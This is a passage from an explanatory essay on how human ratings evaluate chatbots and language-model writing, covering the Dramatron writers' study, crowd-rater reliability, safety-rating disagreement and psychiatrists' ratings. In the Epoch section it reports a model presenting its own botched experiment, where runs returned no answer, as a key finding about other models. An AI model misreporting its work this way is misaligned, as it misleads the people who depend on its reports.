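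The writers also explained some of the faults. When one learned that Dramatron wrote each scene without the previous scene's dialogue, they suggested including it. Others asked for a map of the characters' relationships, or for a small story arc within each scene. With only a low coherence score, the developers would have known that something was wrong but not where to start fixing it.

The writers also did not treat every error as a fault. All of them noticed that Dramatron could get stuck in loops, and one session produced an entire scene about a broken boiler. Some cut the repetition, while one thought it left room for subtext. A director who works with improvisers called mistakes "gifts" to leave for the performers. One writer would choose the suggestion furthest from what they would have written, because they already knew their own ideas. If such a suggestion did not make sense, LaMDA's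 scoring would have given it no credit.

The writers also disagreed about the program's method. All but two were enthusiastic about working down from a log line. The two exceptions write for the stage. They start from a theme and often find their characters last, so starting with a plot summary reverses their usual order. Another participant said that playwrights often discover what a play is about only after finishing it. The same feature can therefore help a television writer and hinder a playwright, even if they agree about the quality of the text.

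### One line, judged twice

In an invented scene, a brother tells his sister that the estate agent was pleased and the sale took only a week. She replies, "You sold Mum's house, and I am angry because it was all I had left of her."

A crowd rater applying LaMDA's three questions would probably call the line sensible, because it follows from what the brother said. It is also specific, because it would fit few other conversations. The rater might also find it interesting, because the sister reveals something personal.

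A playwright would probably cut the sister's line. She names her emotion, gives the reason and explains what the house meant to her, which leaves nothing for the actor to play or the audience to work out. One of the professionals in the Dramatron study judged stage dialogue by whether people really speak like that and whether actors would want to say the lines, and this line does badly on both tests.

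The playwright might keep only "You sold Mum's house." The line works because the brother already knows this, so she must have another reason for saying it. But the shorter version would score no higher on LaMDA's questions. It is no more sensible or specific than the original, and some raters might find it less interesting without the revelation.

The playwright's standard isn't better for every kind of dialogue. A user who asks a chatbot whether it has cancelled their order wants a plain answer without subtext. The line about the house is bad because it doesn't serve its purpose, and LaMDA's raters were not asked to consider a purpose beyond the conversation itself.

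### The survey

After the sessions, 13 of the 15 participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Mirowski and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people. They give no figure for strong agreement with the last two statements.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 13 | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I was surprised by the responses | 12 | 6 |
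| The system was helpful | 11 | 5 |
| I enjoyed writing with it | 10 | 9 |
| I felt I was collaborating with it | 10 | 7 |
| I could express my creative goals | 10 | 3 |
| The scripts feel unique | 9 | 6 |
| It was easy to write with | 8 | not given |
| I'm proud of the final outputs | 6 | not given |

On the ninth statement, more than half felt that they did not own the resulting script.

Eleven people found Dramatron helpful, but only six were proud of the output. This makes sense if writers used it mainly for ideas. One respondent said the generated script was only a starting point and that the writer still had to create their own. A single rating of the script's quality would not have measured this usefulness. Surprise is harder to interpret, because a writer can be surprised by a brilliant twist or by pointless repetition.

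The numbers are also very uncertain. Ten of the 13 script professionals enjoyed the program. If the 13 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with about 50% to 92% of the profession enjoying it. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Respondents from film and television gave the highest ratings on most questions, and those from theatre gave some of the lowest. That fits the complaints about the log line, which is a more familiar starting point in film. But the researchers divided 13 people into three backgrounds (the third was improvisation). With an average of about four people per group, one unusually keen screenwriter could change a group's average a lot.

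Another problem is that the survey's instructions were to reflect on the session and also to consider using a system like Dramatron in the future. A score of 4 for helpfulness might therefore describe the past two hours or what the writer hoped a better version would do.

### What the edits measure

Mirowski and colleagues also compared the generated text with the writers' edited versions. This evidence does not depend on what the writers said about the program in front of its developers.

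One of their measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They divided it by the length of the original. The sister's line has 74 characters, including spaces and punctuation. Cutting it to "You sold Mum's house." removes 53 of them, so the relative distance is 53 / 74, or about 0.72.

Another measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. The researchers first reduced words to their dictionary forms, so "am" and "was" count as the same word. The sister's original line then has 15 different words, and the short version has four, all of which appear in the original. The similarity is 4 / 15, or about 0.27.

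Both measures detect a heavy edit but not the reason for it. The playwright may have found the line useless, or may have been delighted to find a good short line inside a bad long one. An unedited passage is just as ambiguous, since the writer might have admired it or run out of time. The researchers treat the distances as signs of engagement with the program, which is safer than treating them as quality scores.

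When they edited, eight participants mostly removed text and four mostly added it. Three of the four who added text were interested in staging their scripts, but the participant who did stage some mostly cut. Writers tended to delete long location descriptions and repetitive dialogue, and to rewrite the descriptions of characters. They edited the plot outline least. This fits their praise for how Dramatron handled structure, although an outline also needs less polish than lines an actor will speak.

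The researchers also compared the versions writers chose from Dramatron's output with the ones they rejected. The chosen scene summaries did not share more words with the log line than the rejected ones did, and tended to share fewer. The chosen dialogue was not significantly less repetitive than the alternatives, possibly because writers could choose a repetitive scene for one good exchange and cut the rest, but that comparison covered only three cases.

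### Five scripts on stage

In August 2022, five scripts written with Dramatron appeared at the Edmonton International Fringe Theatre Festival in Canada under the title *Plays By Bots*. At each of the seven performances, a cast of four to six experienced improvisers opened a sealed envelope on stage, read the first half of a script they had not seen, and then improvised the ending.

Two professional reviewers wrote about the show, and both liked it. One wrote that it "proves that artificial intelligence can in fact write a hit Fringe play". The other found the dialogue somewhat flat and full of declarations, but thought this suited the performers' deadpan style. The playwrights had complained about the same fault, but in performance it got laughs. One performer said the mistakes were "the joy" of the script, and another wanted more of them.

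A full production tests things that an interview cannot, such as whether actors can work with the lines and whether an audience stays interested. But it also makes it very hard to tell who deserves the credit. The director had written and edited the scripts with Dramatron, the cast supplied the delivery and half of the story, and the audience had heard beforehand that a computer was involved. The first reviewer also credited the actors, and singled out a performer who carried on in Dramatron's voice after the script ended. Isolating the program's contribution would require the same cast to perform scripts from another source in the same way, without the audience knowing which scripts were which.

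The director was also the study's first participant, had three sessions with Dramatron, and made suggestions that helped shape it. The director also relayed the performers' views to the researchers. These are useful reports from people who did the work, but they are not an independent assessment.

### What fifteen writers can establish

The study measured whether Dramatron was useful within a writer's way of working. Usefulness depends on more than the quality of the text, because a poor scene can give a writer a good idea. Nobody assessed whether the finished scripts were better than the ones the same writers would have produced alone.

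A small group can be good at finding problems. If one writer in five would mention a fault, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) that at least one of 15 independent writers mentions it. If only one in 20 would mention it, the chance is about 54%. One writer is enough to put a problem on the list, whereas a perceptive rater could be outvoted under LaMDA's majority rule.

The disadvantage is that one person can shape the findings. The teaching playwright supplied the remark about the cat, the comparison with students and the description of the upset woman. Two other participants always appear together in the quotations, so their views may not be independent. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but they give little idea of how many writers would care about them.

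The participants had also agreed to spend two hours with an AI program, which writers who dislike such tools would be less likely to do. Mirowski and colleagues describe all 15 as having experience with AI writing tools, although their survey analysis separates respondents with such experience from those without. The hosts had built the program and were paying for the session, which might have made some participants kinder. Others had reasons to be harsh, because a program that writes formulaic scripts could take work from them, a concern two participants raised.

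The program changed during the study. After the second participant's sessions, the developers let users edit generated dialogue within the tool. After the eighth, they added a check that generated new text when it detected a loop, and after the ninth they added the science-fiction examples. The program stayed the same only for the last six participants, two of whom used the science-fiction examples and four those based on *Medea*. Making these changes was a good way to develop the tool with its users, and the writers liked seeing their suggestions taken up. But an average over all the participants mixes several versions and does not describe any one of them.

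The study's most serious gap is that it had no comparison group of writers who worked for two hours without help, or with an ordinary language model, and then answered the same questions. One participant found Dramatron much cleaner than their earlier experiences with GPT-2 or GPT-3, and another preferred it to a website of prompts for blocked writers, but these comparisons relied on memory and on whatever the writers had happened to try. The study supports the claim that some professionals found Dramatron useful, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the tool's top-down method and how much from having two free hours to write.

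### Comedians and teaching consultants

In a follow-up, *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues invited 20 professional comedians to three-hour workshops online and at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. The comedians wrote material with large language models, completed a questionnaire on how well the models supported creative work, and discussed the experience in focus groups. They judged jokes and routines for the stage, not how well the models held a conversation.

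Most of them felt that the models failed as creative tools. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s", but said they were a bit less racist. They also objected that safety filters removed minority groups' perspectives along with offensive material, which they saw as a form of censorship. A rater who checks replies against a list of forbidden content could easily pass a bland joke, and would not see the jokes the filter had prevented.

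The comedians already used AI in their work, so their disappointment is harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology. But the two groups used different systems for different tasks, and neither study had a comparison group, so the studies don't show that Dramatron was a better tool.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a team building a chatbot at a private American university in the summer of 2025. The chatbot was meant to advise lecturers on matters such as teaching strategies and how to engage students. One of the researchers joined the team, observed 70.8 hours of its work, read its messages and interviewed both the developers and the teaching consultants who served as experts.

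The consultants were domain experts but not quite professional users, because they advise lecturers and the chatbot would give similar advice to the same people. They could judge whether its suggestions were sound, but only a lecturer with a difficult class could find out whether they helped.

Unlike LaMDA's raters, the consultants worked with the developers to set the criteria for a good reply. They also reviewed the chatbot's output and wrote example conversations for it to learn from. These examples were too few, so the team expanded the data by other means. For evaluation, the team combined the consultants' views with the developers' judgement and scores from a model judge.

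This gave the consultants far more influence than a survey would have, but it was also more demanding. They grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to design criteria for AI with their limited knowledge of it. Some worried about having their expertise built into the training data. Szymanski and colleagues found that the consultants took part anyway because they trusted the institution, believed in the project's purpose and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. A company that hires outside experts by the hour cannot count on any of those motives.

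Evaluation can also become circular when the same people write the examples and set the criteria. A chatbot that imitates the consultants' style may do well on the criteria because it sounds like them, whether or not its advice works in a classroom. The study covered one team, observed by one of its members, so it is better evidence of how such problems arise than of how common they are.

### Staff who grade against their own standard

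In a study unrelated to dialogue, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

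The score was the percentage of checklist items that the work satisfied, and the checklist came from the standards Epoch applies to its staff. At 100%, Epoch would be content to hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models' average of 65% in that round was still a failure. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

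The items on such a checklist are not interchangeable, as one of the failures shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader without experience of such experiments could have found the report clear, specific and interesting.

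*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a further round with six models, again graded by hand. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's grading avoids one weakness of the Dramatron study, because its standard predates the models and applies to people too. But there are few tasks, and they all come from one organisation, whose taste in charts others may not share. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the first round because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. This keeps the test difficult, but the average therefore understates how much of Epoch's routine work models can do.

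The Epoch and Dramatron studies also measured different kinds of usefulness. In Epoch's study, the models worked alone, and the graders asked whether the result could replace an employee's. Dramatron's users could cut, rewrite and borrow from whatever it gave them. Hong and colleagues accept that work that fails their test can still help if someone checks it and fixes each mistake. Whether that is quicker than doing the job from scratch depends on how long the checking takes, which neither study measured.

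## How reliable are crowd ratings?

Fifteen writers can explain what is wrong with a script, but one unusually enthusiastic participant can shift their average rating. Crowd studies can use many more raters and rely on individual quirks averaging out. How well this works depends on why the ratings differ. Adding raters works well against random mistakes, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong number. It helps much less when some raters score everything harshly and others generously, when people from different backgrounds sincerely disagree about what is unsafe, or when everyone's standards change from one year to the next.

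### What averaging repairs

Suppose the true quality of a set of replies has a variance of 0.25, and each rater's score misses the truth by a random error with a variance of 1. A single rater's reliability, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from the replies, which is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. Averaging k raters leaves the differences between replies alone and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r) / k). This is another way of writing kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), the expression from the first section, which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

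k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r at 0.20, a reliability of 0.90 would take 36 raters.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all score a chatbot's replies half a point too high, perhaps because it is so friendly, and also make their own random errors, the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the crowd's score and the truth) is 0.5² + 1/k.

| Raters | Reliability | Mean squared error |
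|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

With a hundred raters, nearly all the remaining error is the shared bias, and adding more raters can't bring the total error below 0.25. Reliability still looks excellent, because adding half a point to every score doesn't change how consistently raters tell the replies apart. The bias does no harm if a developer is comparing two equally friendly chatbots, but if only one is friendly, the bias raises its score by half a point relative to the other.

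### Reliability depends on the question

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how noisy crowd ratings of conversations are. The study used 200 written conversations from ReDial, a public collection in which one person recommends films to another. The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, between December 2025 and January 2026. Each rater read ten conversations, including one known to be bad, and scored each from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities while trying to take the perspective of the person looking for a film.

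The researchers removed seven people who failed attention checks, missed the bad conversation or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,053 evaluations, about five per conversation. Differences between raters count as error in the table's reliabilities.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
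| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

No quality was rated with a reliability above 0.75, the researchers' threshold for good reliability. Reaching that level would take about seven raters for accuracy and about 22 for humanness, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The researchers paid £3.75 for ten conversations, so 22 ratings of a single conversation would cost about £8.

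The low figure for humanness is weak evidence that crowds can't judge it. Both speakers in these conversations were human, so there was probably little difference in humanness to detect. Raters might agree much more about chatbots, some of which sound stilted.

The figure for accuracy may overstate the raters' agreement, because they may partly have been agreeing that a conversation went well. Ratings of accuracy, ease of use and transparency tended to rise and fall together, as did ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influences every answer. The raters also had little time to form separate opinions. At the median of 23 minutes for ten conversations, they had just over two minutes to read each one and answer 18 questions about it.

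*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) reports higher agreement than Müller and colleagues found. For its CRSArena-Eval dataset, 109 Prolific workers judged 467 conversations between people and nine recommendation chatbots, producing 20,962 annotations. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.44 over seven qualities, compared with an average of 0.22 for the 18 alphas in the Müller study.

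Joko's checks were demanding. Workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions and score every reply before scoring the whole conversation. The task also contained hidden test questions with expert-verified answers, and Joko excluded anyone who matched the experts on fewer than 30% of them. But the nine chatbots also varied in quality, which makes agreement easier.

An older set of ratings, AB-ReDial, is a closer match for the study by Müller and colleagues. Its raters judged the same seven qualities as Joko's, but for ReDial's conversations between people. Its alphas average 0.33, roughly halfway between the other two results. The better checks, the shorter questionnaire and the wider range of quality may all have contributed to Joko's figure, but we can't tell from these datasets how much each one did.

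### Better questions and better raters

Joko's results show that narrower questions, a common remedy for noise, don't always help. One of the seven questions was whether the chatbot suggested something that matched the user's interests within the first three exchanges. Its alpha was 0.29, compared with 0.57 for the vague question about the rater's overall impression. Outside raters have to guess a user's interests, so narrowing the question didn't remove the guesswork. Alpha was 0.48 for whether the user finally accepted a suggestion, which is easier to see in the text.

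Researchers can also select better raters. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, before letting them rate machine-written summaries. All of them had approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Even so, 62 failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. Only 26 passed the full test, which compared their ratings with the researchers' own, and 12 of those completed a further ten tasks. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of these 12 workers.

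Removing the workers who failed the attention check raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The 12 who finished also seemed to agree with one another better than specialists did. Their closest pair reached a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the closest pair among three researchers. This comparison favours the workers, because 12 people form 66 pairs and three people form only three. On a subset of the data, the workers matched expert judgements less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped. Their process had found careful people who agreed with one another but did not necessarily rate correctly.

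Brief training for crowd workers has had poor results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a language model. Workers who saw texts by GPT-3, then a leading model, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They often based their guesses on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 already handled well.

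The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short trainings: extra instructions, three practice texts with explanations, or three pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and no method improved it consistently across the three kinds of text. This is evidence against quick training but provides little evidence about longer courses. Recognising machine writing is also a different skill from judging whether a reply is good.

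For comparing chatbots, rating more conversations often reduces noise more than adding raters to each one. With the earlier variances and 1,000 ratings per chatbot, five ratings on each of 200 conversations give the chatbot's average a standard error of about 0.047. One rating on each of 1,000 conversations lowers it to 0.035, because the average depends less on which conversations were sampled.

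Müller and colleagues advise against relying on single ratings, and they are clearly right when the goal is to judge an individual conversation. Several ratings per item also make sense when the labels will be used for training, as LaMDA's were, or when conversations are expensive to collect.

### Raters who consult a language model

Raters' errors are not independent if the raters get their answers from the same source. Suppose a third of raters copy their scores from one language model, which scores friendly replies one point too high. If the other raters are right on average, the crowd's average score for those replies will be a third of a point too high, whether there are 30 raters or 3,000. The copied scores will also agree with each other, so copying may make the ratings look more reliable.

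*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. That may mean newer researchers overlook such answers, but more experienced researchers have also run more studies.

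Workers' own reports suggest that using language models is common. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed about this problem also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

All these figures are for written answers, so they could be too high or too low for ratings. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 takes a second, so asking a model helps a rater who wants to avoid reading a long conversation much more than one who has already read it.

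Ratings copied from a language model would also be harder to detect than copied written answers. The researchers who had noticed model-written answers mostly recognised them by their style or by how fast the worker had finished, and a rating has no writing style. Most of these researchers had found such answers despite taking precautions, usually warnings and attention checks. Attention checks were designed to catch people who skim, and a language model follows hidden instructions more reliably than a bored person does.

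Some accounts may be run by bots. Zhang, Mille and colleagues mention research from 2022 that found bots on Mechanical Turk. When one of their 12 selected workers disagreed unusually often with the others, the researchers checked a log of when that worker had clicked each score. Such logs can show that someone scored four summaries within seconds of opening them, but a bot could be programmed to click at a human pace.

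### Strict and lenient raters

A strict rater might take a point off everything. If the same people rate every chatbot, this cancels out in the comparison. It becomes a problem when different people rate different chatbots, which is common on platforms where workers come and go.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) showed how misleading crowd ratings can be in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They tested short stories instead of dialogue, and used GPT-2, which was already an old model. GPT-2 wrote a story for each of 200 prompts from an online forum, and the researchers compared these with stories that forum users had written for the same prompts. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the task for the human stories on three days, with new workers each time, always starting on a weekday morning. Three English teachers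 also rated the same stories.

| Raters | Stories | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, one kind shown | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both kinds shown | Human | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both kinds shown | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
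| Teachers | Human | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

On likability, GPT-2's stories scored slightly above the day 1 score for human stories and well below the day 2 score. A researcher who ran the task only once could have published either result. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a later study of machine-written stories, also reports quite different results from running the same pilot on Mechanical Turk at different times.

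Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories seem to have adjusted to them and scored more generously. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, a gap appeared between the human and GPT-2 scores. GPT-2's average relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70, although its stories were the same.

Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, and note that teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 for rating 200 stories compared with $144 for workers. But the groups differed in how they worked as well as in expertise. The same three teachers rated both kinds of story, a week apart, while a different set of workers rated each kind. The teachers could remember what a good story looked like, and they said it had taken them 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale. Most workers rated only one or two. When workers had a human story to compare with, they found the same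 differences as the teachers, though the differences were smaller.

Carelessness also made the ratings less reliable. Karpinska and colleagues considered a median of 40 seconds a low bar for a paragraph-long story, but removing the workers who fell below it would have discarded 42% of the ratings on average. The platform's recorded times hid this problem because the clock kept running while workers had several tasks open. It recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker whose real median was 13 seconds. Such workers were often among the most productive. A few people supplied more than half of the ratings, so collecting three ratings per story did not produce hundreds of independent opinions.

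Müller and colleagues also calculated a simpler intraclass correlation, which was zero for 17 of their 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to some raters being stricter than others, but a fault in the estimate seems a more likely cause. The model behind their main results also counts differences in strictness as error, yet it gives reliabilities of 0.12 to 0.30 for a single rater, and their alphas are similar.

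The simplest way to correct for uneven strictness is to have each rater judge every system, preferably side by side. Otherwise, researchers can subtract each rater's average score, but that requires many ratings from each person. Karpinska and colleagues also suggest limiting how many items each worker rates, so that a few fast workers don't dominate the results. But too low a limit leaves too little data to tell a strict rater from one who happened to get bad stories.

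### When people really disagree

Treating every difference between raters as error assumes that each reply has one true score. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) questioned this assumption for safety ratings in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 American raters of different ages and ethnic groups to judge 350 conversations from the LaMDA project, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from reading different material.

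Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single yes counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 judgements of each conversation. About 60% of all judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Even with 104 raters, the crowd's majority verdict differed from the label given by the company's safety experts on 34% of conversations. The expert saw a danger and the majority did not on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Random errors by that many people would largely cancel out, and there is no obvious reason for them to be so heavily in one direction. The crowd and the experts probably applied different standards.

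Differences between demographic groups are harder to summarise because they depend on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The groups were also small, with 13 multiracial raters and 25 white raters, so a few individuals could have a large effect on the results.

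*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses chatbot safety ratings with a statistical model that considers several rater characteristics at once. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of them did. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among white and South Asian raters. Comparing all women with all men would have mostly hidden this. Older raters also called fewer conversations unsafe, though the effect of age varied between ethnic groups.

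*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) examines several collections of safety ratings and finds that both demographic background and cultural region help to predict a rating, even after allowing for differences between individual raters and items. There were exceptions, which the paper attributes mostly to gaps in the data, such as a poor balance of cultures.

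When raters really disagree, the score depends on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another would call a reply unsafe. If the first group makes up 70% of the raters, 38% of all raters will call the reply unsafe and the majority will call it safe. If the proportions are reversed, 62% will call it unsafe. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions only makes each result more certain.

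LaMDA's safety votes may have had this problem, because so few of its raters were 65 or older. If older people generally see fewer dangers, as the 2023 analysis suggests, those raters may have been stricter than the public as a whole.

It helps to recruit raters who resemble the intended users, and to publish the share of each group that objected along with the majority label. But these steps don't show which disagreements are sincere, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always separate honest differences from mistakes. For example, one reason they removed raters was that they gave every conversation the same label. Raters who do this usually aren't reading, but it could also be the honest opinion of someone who rarely finds anything offensive.

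Asking people to rate some conversations again a few weeks later would help separate differences of opinion from mistakes, because people should be more likely to repeat a rating that reflects their opinion than one they gave by mistake. Qualification tests can hide differences of opinion. A test that admits only people who share the researchers' view of what is unsafe will produce excellent agreement, partly by excluding anyone who disagrees.

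### Standards that rise over time

Even the same person may not apply the same standard for long. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote that both answers are bad, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracks how often they did so for models that never changed. It covers 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, averaging 17.1% over the whole period. Among the 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

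Voters continued to recognise the better model in 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell during the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore comes from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

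A changing crowd explains only part of the rise. Individual voters who were active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. The voter labels come from network addresses, so one "voter" may be a household or an office, but that is unlikely to create a steady trend.

People might also have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. On easy, single-message prompts in English, the rise was smaller but still 1.30 points a month. The data include categories for the prompts but not their text, so prompts could still have become harder in ways the categories miss. We also can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot bad ones.

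The obvious explanation is that people had got used to better chatbots. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes, including those on new models, that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

If raters' expectations rise, a developer who compares this year's scores with last year's could mistake the change for a decline in the product. LaMDA's percentages of sensible and interesting replies could drift in the same way, because raters also judge each reply on its own. Pairwise choices, in which raters pick the better of two options, are safer for comparisons over time.

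Fixed reference items can correct for the drift. The Arena study took 18 unchanged models, 17 of which seemed to be getting significantly worse. For each model, it estimated the general trend from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting that trend reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

In a hypothetical example, raters reject 20% of a chatbot's replies in January and 24% of an updated version's in July. Over the same period, their rejection rate for a fixed set of old replies, mixed in with the new ones, rises by 10 percentage points. By January's standard, then, the update lowered the chatbot's rejection rate by about 6 points. The raw 24% still matters because people who use the chatbot in July will judge it by July's standard, so the study recommends publishing both figures.

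## How reliable are expert ratings?

Using experts does not guarantee agreement, although they should be less prone to some of these problems. They know the subject, and a study usually has few enough of them to train together and have everyone rate everything. When Müller and colleagues asked crowd raters to judge conversations about films, a single rater's reliability was between 0.12 and 0.30. For three psychiatrists who judged replies about mental health, it was between 0.09 and 0.30.

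### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues, who ran the psychiatrists' study, wrote 90 messages from imaginary users. The messages covered ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use, and varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied once to every message.

In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists discussed what each score on the rating scales meant and practised on other examples. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. The best score on every scale was 5, so a 5 for severity of harm meant no foreseeable harm. Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes followed.

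The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater and for the average of all three, followed by each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
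| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

With all eight factors pooled, the ICC is 0.269 for one rater and, by the averaging formula, 0.525 for the average of three (3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269)). The pooled single-rater figure is higher than those for six of the eight individual factors. The eight figures average 0.21, which would give only 0.44 for three raters. Pooling probably raises the ICC because the psychiatrists agreed that replies generally did better on relevance, say, than on boundaries, but such agreement doesn't help distinguish good replies from bad ones.

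A psychiatrist's rating was typically only about half a point from the average of all three. Most replies also scored well, and such a narrow range of scores lowers an ICC.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on some topics than on others. Their ratings differed from the three-rater mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest of any topic. Jafari and colleagues conclude that disagreement was greatest where safety mattered most, although the psychiatrists disagreed very slightly more about replies on hallucinations than about those on suicide. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

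### What the average conceals

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about engagement, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and context, because advice that suits one community can be completely wrong for another.

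The experts disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, and explained that only replies reminding users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high score. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

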